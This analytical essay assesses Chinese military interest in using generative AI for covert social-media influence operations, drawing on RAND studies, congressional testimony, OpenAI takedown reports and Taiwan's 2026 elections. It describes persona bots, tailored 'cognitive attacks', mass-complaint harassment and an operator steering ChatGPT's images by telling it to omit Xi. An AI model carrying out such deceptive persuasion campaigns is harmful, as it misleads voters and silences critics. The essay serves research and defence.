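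Smith and colleagues divide China's turn to foreign social media into three phases: renewed enthusiasm for propaganda from 2013 to 2016, early experiments in 2017 and 2018, and a "full embrace" from 2019 to 2023. They find that the Party-state began building its capability in the 2010s and is clearly interested in using AI. They also find that Chinese military researchers are doing cutting-edge work and that China is well placed to run large-scale manipulation campaigns.

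The study also discusses the weaknesses of Chinese influence operations at some length. Its chapter on Li's vision opens with his own account of them, and a later chapter has a section on them. According to The Washington Times, Li thought that earlier efforts were unsophisticated and therefore easy to identify, and that China's online campaigns were less effective than America's. The study also describes the "50 Cent Army", the commentators whom the state supposedly pays by the post, as inefficient after 15 years of effort.

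Li had an interest in saying so, because he was proposing a replacement, but outside observers with no such interest agree with him. RAND's *China, AI, and Social Media Manipulation* (2024), the newsletter that announced the study, also describes China's results as "limited so far" and adds that generative AI could dramatically improve China's capabilities.

*The United States Isn't Ready for the New Age of AI-Fueled Disinformation* (Beauchamp-Mustafaga and Marcellino, 2023) called Li "no outlier" but the "ultimate insider", and treated his articles as a "harbinger" of a coming flood of AI-assisted operations. A year later, the newsletter was more cautious, saying that he "may be" the Chinese military's leading expert on generative AI and "may also be" an advocate of using it for large bot networks. The Washington Times' account has no such hedge and says that he is leading the military into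 adopting AI.

### From a published design to a working system

There is good reason to take Li seriously. One of his 2019 co-authors worked at Base 311, and their article appeared only months after Taiwan accused the unit's parent force of interfering in its elections. Hu Huaping, who worked on the same article, studied the role of social media in Donald Trump's first impeachment, and the 2024 study concludes that Hu was working on content tailored to American political debate. Li published in a military journal over several years and kept his PLA co-authors after he changed employers.

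The grants that Marcellino and colleagues list for this research come from the National Social Science Fund, which is a state fund, not a military one. Beauchamp-Mustafaga reports that Li also continues to receive PLA money. This suggests that someone in the PLA values his research, but armed forces pay for many studies that never lead to equipment.

These connections show that Li had access to the people who run influence operations, but they do not show that those people agreed with him, as the phrase "no outlier" implies they did. Articles by other authors are better evidence of agreement. Beauchamp-Mustafaga found at least two by PLA researchers that explicitly call for the PLA to adopt social bots. One, from 2022, urges it to "have the courage" to use them against an enemy's social networks. Li was therefore not alone in his views, but two articles are not enough to establish what commanders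 had decided.

A working system would need things that a diagram can leave out. Its accounts would have to get past the platforms' checks. Its models would need current data about the audience, but PLA information warfare researchers have complained that their own institutions do not share data. Staff would have to supervise the output, and officials would have to accept any political risk it carries. In April 2023, two authors in *PLA Daily*, the military's newspaper, wrote that full use of generative AI across the armed forces still seemed "relatively far away".

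Li's later writing supports the same conclusion. According to Yang, Li wrote in 2023 that automated posting was still inefficient and that China still had to rely on human labour. He had published his first system model about seven years earlier, so if a successful version existed by 2023, he either did not know about it or was not free to say so. Beauchamp-Mustafaga and Marcellino noted the same year that humans still seemed to be running a large pro-Beijing network that Meta had exposed. More than half a million Facebook users followed at least one of its accounts, but the network had only marginal real-world results.

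Smith and colleagues answer that language models have since supplied what Li was missing. They argue that existing models are sufficient for his system and that China "likely has the capacity to operationalize" it. Their claim about capacity is convincing, and the campaigns reported in 2026 suggest that operators can join the parts together, if crudely. But that capacity depends very little on Li. Once anyone can download a capable model, a competent team could build something similar without having read him. His articles are now better evidence of what some people in the PLA want than of what the PLA can do.

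A suitable model may also need more adaptation than this suggests. Recorded Future (2025), a company that analyses security threats, judged that the PLA and China's defence industry were probably prioritising specialised models for intelligence work because general-purpose ones had limitations. Propaganda is less demanding, since a social media post does not have to be accurate, but access to a model still does not guarantee a system fit for military use.

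Beauchamp-Mustafaga observes that difference in his more careful statements. He told the commission that "at least some in the PLA" were very likely ready to seize on generative AI, which is easier to defend than a claim about the whole force. *Generative AI's Potential Role in Information Warfare*, a presentation from that November (Beauchamp-Mustafaga, Marcellino and Narayanan, 2024), treated Taiwan as a case of how the Chinese military "may adopt" the technology.

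Testing whether the content persuades people would be another obstacle. Yang reports that state-backed researchers are developing a simulated environment, built from real-world data, cognitive science and models of social networks, to check whether AI-generated content moves opinion in the intended direction. Such a simulation could reveal faults in the software cheaply, but it is a poor test of persuasion because the simulated people respond as its designers assume real people would. If the designers assume that people follow an apparent majority, a campaign that fakes one will succeed in the simulation even if Taiwanese voters would ignore it.

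## The 2024 testimony and the evidence up to 2026

On 1 February 2024, eight months before RAND published its long study of Li Bicheng, Beauchamp-Mustafaga testified before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress created. The commission's *February 1 2024 Hearing Transcript* (2024) lists him on a panel about China's race to transform its military through AI and quantum technology.

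In his 2024 testimony, Beauchamp-Mustafaga judged that PLA authors were clearly interested in using generative AI for influence operations and that the PLA had the technical ability to do it. But he had no direct evidence that it was doing so, and he considered the effect of its past operations very uncertain.

### What PLA authors hoped for and feared

The PLA "did not really pay attention" to ChatGPT until March 2023, four months after its release. Most authors then wrote about using the technology for things the PLA already wanted to do, such as writing posts and spreading them through social bots. In April 2023, researchers at an institute that supplies command systems to the PLA wrote that a bot with a personality and a political leaning could hold long conversations and would be harder to notice than a human commentator. A June article proposed "precision cognitive attacks", in which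 a model works out a person's preferences from their data and writes messages to match. It also suggested that AI could divide a society cheaply by sorting people into small groups that each see only their own information.

PLA authors also worried that Western chatbots would gradually pass Western values on to their users. Beauchamp-Mustafaga found nobody in the PLA proposing a deliberately pro-Party model for foreigners, but he pointed out that China's censorship rules would make its public models lean toward the Party anyway. This kind of influence needs no fake accounts, so the usual detection methods would miss it.

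Some PLA authors had doubts. Hu Xiaofeng, a well-known PLA researcher, wrote in March 2023 that generative AI should "neither be underestimated nor overestimated", and listed problems with training data, transparency and people's confidence in the models. According to another article, models produce made-up facts and handle puns and historical allusions poorly. Beauchamp-Mustafaga still thought the technology would almost certainly improve on the PLA's own language skills.

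Beauchamp-Mustafaga found it "difficult to overstate" how much PLA researchers feared American use of the same tools. Many believed that the US government was building them or had already used them against China, and they saw press reports about covert American campaigns as confirmation. They also felt that China was behind. The April 2023 article cited Chinese experts who estimated that the country's companies were two to three years behind ChatGPT and its defence industry further behind. Because PLA authors often use the American threat to justify Chinese efforts, he recommended an independent review of whether US information campaigns do more good than harm.

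### Ability without evidence of use

Beauchamp-Mustafaga was confident that the PLA could obtain a suitable language model. It could download an open model such as Falcon or the leaked version of Meta's LLaMA, or get around the location checks on OpenAI's services. Chinese developers were also working on an estimated 130 large language models by September 2023. Even the original ChatGPT would have been "more than adequate" for the PLA's basic needs, so it did not need the best model available.

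He offered three explanations for the lack of evidence that the PLA had adopted generative AI: open sources might not reveal it, the PLA might be slow, or it might have decided that the technology was not worth pursuing. He noted that researchers from the Strategic Support Force, who would probably have supported such work, had published relatively little on it. He took this as a sign that not much was happening, though it could equally reflect secrecy.

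Later in the testimony he said the question was not whether the PLA would adopt generative AI in its cyber operations, but "how quickly and successfully". This seems to conflict with his third explanation, unless a decision against the technology in 2023 would only have delayed its adoption. That is plausible given how much importance the Party attaches to AI. But he gave no date for adoption, so a continued absence of evidence cannot count against his forecast.

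He thought politics might slow adoption more than technology would. Chinese experts had asked ChatGPT where COVID-19 came from, and it answered "China". An officer whose bots gave that answer abroad could expect trouble at home, because even covert operations apparently have to keep to the Party's talking points. Units might therefore avoid generative AI, or spend time building politically reliable models that would probably perform worse.

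### Sorting American politicians

The testimony also describes a 2021 article by researchers from the National University of Defense Technology and the Strategic Support Force. The researchers trained several models on the Twitter posts of 21 prominent US politicians, including senior officials in the Trump administration. They used the models to predict the views of 20 senators and governors and sort them into four political factions. A version of BERT performed best, and "intelligence analysts" checked its assessments. They said they had also analysed 75 members of Congress and 39 governors.

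Beauchamp-Mustafaga inferred that the work was meant to identify politicians whom China could support or oppose. He called it the first open-source evidence of how part of the Party-state could use social media to choose candidates for election interference, and concluded that some in the PLA were considering this by 2020. He linked it to a declassified US intelligence assessment of the 2022 midterm elections, which found that Chinese officials probably saw some election activity as consistent with standing guidance to counter "anti-China" politicians. He also cited late-1990s press reports of PLA involvement in efforts aimed at US elections.

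The study supports a weaker conclusion. Its authors said they wanted to help analysts judge American political leanings and the future of US-China relations, which is ordinary work for an intelligence service. An embassy could use the same list to decide whom to invite to dinner. A famous senator's views on China are easy to find without a neural network. Automation would be more useful for the thousands of state and local officials whose posts probably nobody in Beijing has read, and US intelligence reports that Beijing has increased its efforts at that level. Such a list could help someone planning to interfere in an election, but the study doesn't describe a plan to do so.

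### Signs of improvement and reasons for spending

Beauchamp-Mustafaga told the commission that Chinese operations seemed to be improving on their "previously middling performance", perhaps partly because of generative AI. He cited an April 2023 ASPI review that judged the operations "increasingly effective". In September 2023, Microsoft reported that some suspected Chinese accounts had been using AI-made images since about March, and that these drew more engagement from real users. In December, ASPI described "Shadow Play", a pro-China YouTube campaign with AI voiceovers and an unusually large audience. Taiwanese officials accused the Ministry of State Security of making videos with fake presenters to attack President Tsai before the January 2024 election, but the videos reportedly drew little attention.

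None of these cases was traced to the PLA. Beauchamp-Mustafaga interpreted Microsoft's finding as evidence of small-scale experimentation. The reports are better evidence that AI improved the production of content than that the content persuaded people.

He argued that Beijing's continued spending suggests it thinks the operations are worthwhile. One possible reason for the spending is that its open propaganda is so badly received that any covert help is welcome. Another is that officials waste money on ineffective campaigns because they think Xi Jinping wants them. If the second explanation is right, the spending is little evidence that anyone in Beijing has seen good results. The PLA would also have a reason to adopt generative AI whether or not it works, because Xi wants the armed forces to use AI.

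Beauchamp-Mustafaga recommended that platforms do more against fake accounts and label AI-generated content, although labels that rely on users to disclose it will not stop a covert operator. He asked the government to fund detection tools, teach its employees and the public to recognise fakes, and consider watermarks for its own statements.

He also wanted more published evidence: a nonpartisan, declassified assessment after the 2024 US election, a yearly report on foreign influence efforts, and a similar disclosure from Taiwan. He suggested talks with Beijing on AI-driven manipulation. He thought China might well break an agreement, but that Washington could then publicly hold it to account.

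### OpenAI's reports on Chinese users

Since the testimony, much of the most detailed evidence has come from OpenAI, which can see what users ask its models to do. GBH's *OpenAI takes down covert operations tied to China and other countries* (2025) describes two early cases. In one, a China-linked group used ChatGPT to debug code and write sales descriptions for a tool that supposedly sent reports of Western protests to Chinese security services. In the other, an operation generated what looked like marketing material for its own fake social media campaigns. Sales material is a poor guide to what a product can do, but if such groups sell their services, the PLA could be a customer without running any accounts itself.

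OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) gives a fuller account of one user, whom the company linked to Chinese law enforcement. In October 2025, this person asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against Sanae Takaichi, who has since become Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused. Later that month, the user asked it to polish a progress report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT's help. Investigators found matching posts on several platforms. Hardly anyone had seen them. The YouTube videos had no more than four views each, and the campaign's most popular image on Pixiv, a Japanese art site, had 108.

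The user's other reports described a much larger effort, with 300 operators in one province alone. They mentioned experiments with DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, Chinese models that anyone can download and run privately, though OpenAI could not confirm this. One report recorded more than 50,000 posts on Western platforms, of which fewer than 150 (under 0.3 per cent) had received over 300 shares or comments. The figure is fairly credible because an operator writing for superiors has little reason to understate success. According to Savov's *OpenAI says ChatGPT refused to help Chinese influence operations*, China's foreign ministry saw no "basis for this accusation".

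Engagement is the wrong measure for some of what the user described, because harassment can silence someone without persuading anybody. The operators claimed to have provoked a critic of the Party into arguments on X and then filed thousands of complaints about his replies. OpenAI found that X had restricted his account but could not establish why.

In June, OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) described two more groups. The first probably worked for a private Chinese technology company with provincial governments as clients. Its members posed as Americans and used ChatGPT to write comments and make images blaming data centres for high electricity bills. They also asked it for code to automate logins. One of their reports recommended building believable everyday personas on Facebook, much as Base 311's broadcasters had in 2018. The second group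 produced comments and cartoons attacking US tariffs and technology policy. Its vocabulary resembled that of China's public security system, but OpenAI could not establish who employed the group.

Neither campaign gained much genuine engagement. OpenAI placed the second in the lowest of six categories for how far an operation spreads. The company has a stake in the matter because it depends on data centres and because accounts tied to the second group had spread false claims about it. But a company trying to exaggerate the threat would be unlikely to have given the campaign the lowest rating.

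The second group also found an easy way to avoid the political problem that Beauchamp-Mustafaga had raised, which was to tell ChatGPT to draw only President Trump and leave out Xi. A model used to attack foreigners is unlikely to produce anything awkward about the Party. The risk is greater with bots that talk freely with strangers, who can ask about anything.

A Russian case in the February report helps explain why fluent text has achieved so little. A user generated seven posts with a single prompt, and six of them appeared on different X accounts. One post had more than 150,000 views on an account with over 600,000 followers, while another had 57 views on an account with 827 followers. OpenAI concluded that the size of the following probably mattered more than the use of AI.

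Neither report identifies the PLA. That is only weak evidence that the PLA is inactive, because OpenAI can observe only people who use its products. The open models Beauchamp-Mustafaga named in his 2024 testimony were developed outside China. A PLA unit can now run a capable Chinese model on its own computers, so the technical obstacle is smaller and an American company is less likely to notice.

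### Taiwan's local elections in November 2026

Taiwan's National Security Bureau counted more than 2.5 million false or disputed items from China in the first nine months of 2026, up from 1.69 million a year earlier, though the count depends partly on how hard the bureau looked. The bureau told lawmakers that China was using AI to study candidates and polls as well as to make videos, according to AsiaOne's *Taiwan security agency flags rise in Chinese disinformation ahead of local elections* (2026). Beijing has previously denied interfering in Taiwan's elections.

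Journalists from the BBC and The Reporter, a Taiwanese outlet, traced more than 500 fake videos attacking the ruling DPP. One video put the face of Puma Shen, the party's candidate for mayor of Taipei, on a man taking drugs. *九合一選舉倒數！BBC、《報導者》揭中國利用AI深偽技術介選台灣* (洪, 2026) reports that the videos had drawn tens of millions of views since May 2025, more than half of them in the last four months before the vote. The investigation linked some of the accounts to a Chinese company called Borderless. Many accounts that claimed to be in Taiwan used simplified characters, and posting was concentrated in office hours. The simplified characters suggest that an operation that makes AI videos may not use AI for the rest of its work.

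The Taiwanese research group Doublethink Lab found that posts from 100 suspected China-linked Threads accounts had attracted more than 25 million views, according to *Suspected China-linked Threads accounts targeted Taiwan polls with thousands of posts* (2026) by the Singaporean broadcaster CNA. webindia123's *US report flags China's use of AI personas in Taiwan's local elections* (2026) reports on Vanderbilt University research into AI-generated personas that promoted pro-Beijing narratives before the vote.

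The view counts are far higher than any in OpenAI's Chinese cases, so such operations can sometimes find an audience. But one person can account for many views, and views do not measure persuasion.

Taiwan's government reported nearly 2,700 accounts to Meta, which removed them all, according to 三立新聞網's *數千萬觀看！AI深偽片狂攻賴清德、沈伯洋 BBC找到背後「真正兇手」* (2026). Meta had taken down a China-linked network earlier in the year, as QOSHE's *Beijing's Foreign Influence Tactics, Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) notes.

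Attribution was no easier than in earlier elections. Police had handled 251 cases of election disinformation by 16 November and passed on 145, involving 193 Taiwanese suspects, for further investigation. A senior police official quoted by Chew (2026) in *Tackling doubt and distrust* said it was hard to tell whether the material came from China because the people behind it hid their locations. Some of the operators may have had no connection with Beijing, and the published accounts do not identify a PLA unit behind any of this activity.

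The DPP won 10 of the 22 races for mayor and county magistrate, twice as many as four years earlier, according to УНН's *Правляча партія Тайваню здобула найкращий результат за десятиліття* (2026). As in 2018 and 2020, the result alone cannot show what effect the operations had. Experts told Chew that the aim may be to make people distrust democracy, whoever wins.

### RAND's 2026 review of PLA writing

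Chase and Marcellino returned to the PLA's views of AI in March 2026, with two new co-authors and without Beauchamp-Mustafaga. Their paper, *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026), reviews more than 100 articles published between January 2024 and July 2025. Most dealt with "kill chains", the steps from finding a target to striking it, and a smaller number with logistics. The paper leaves the use of advanced AI in influence operations to future research and refers readers to the 2024 testimony.

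This does not mean the PLA has lost interest in influence operations, because Wang and colleagues chose a different subject. Most of their 16 journals cover weapons, computing and control systems, and the list does not include *Military Correspondent*, which Beauchamp-Mustafaga drew on repeatedly.

Some of their findings are still relevant. They found many reports of PLA units using AI in logistics, but only conceptual discussion of using it to speed up combat decisions. The gap between what PLA authors write about and what the force has visibly adopted therefore extends beyond influence operations. In 2023, PLA authors discussed "information cocoons" as a way to divide an enemy's society, but by 2024 some feared that AI would trap their own commanders in one.

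Wang and colleagues found no articles devoted to "politically reliable" AI and suggest that the PLA may take such reliability for granted. Engineers working on target recognition may also have little reason to write about it. The political obstacle could still be serious for propaganda units.

The German Marshall Fund's *Washington Is Helping Beijing "Tell China's Story Well"* reports that the PLA displayed an Information Operations Group with AI-equipped vehicles for "real-time information warfare" at China's military parade in September 2025. The vehicles are poor evidence that the PLA uses AI to run fake accounts, because militaries also use the term "information operations" for hacking and jamming, and Wang and colleagues list "cyberelectromagnetic" attack and defence among the forces China had planned to display.

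Wang and colleagues ask how often ideas in PLA journals reach deployment, and whether the research reliably predicts what the PLA will field. The answers would help analysts judge Beauchamp-Mustafaga's forecast, which relies heavily on published research. PLA enthusiasm for social bots is a weak reason to expect a working system if most such ideas are never fielded, but if many are fielded within a few years, the articles of 2023 deserve more weight, even without a confirmed case.
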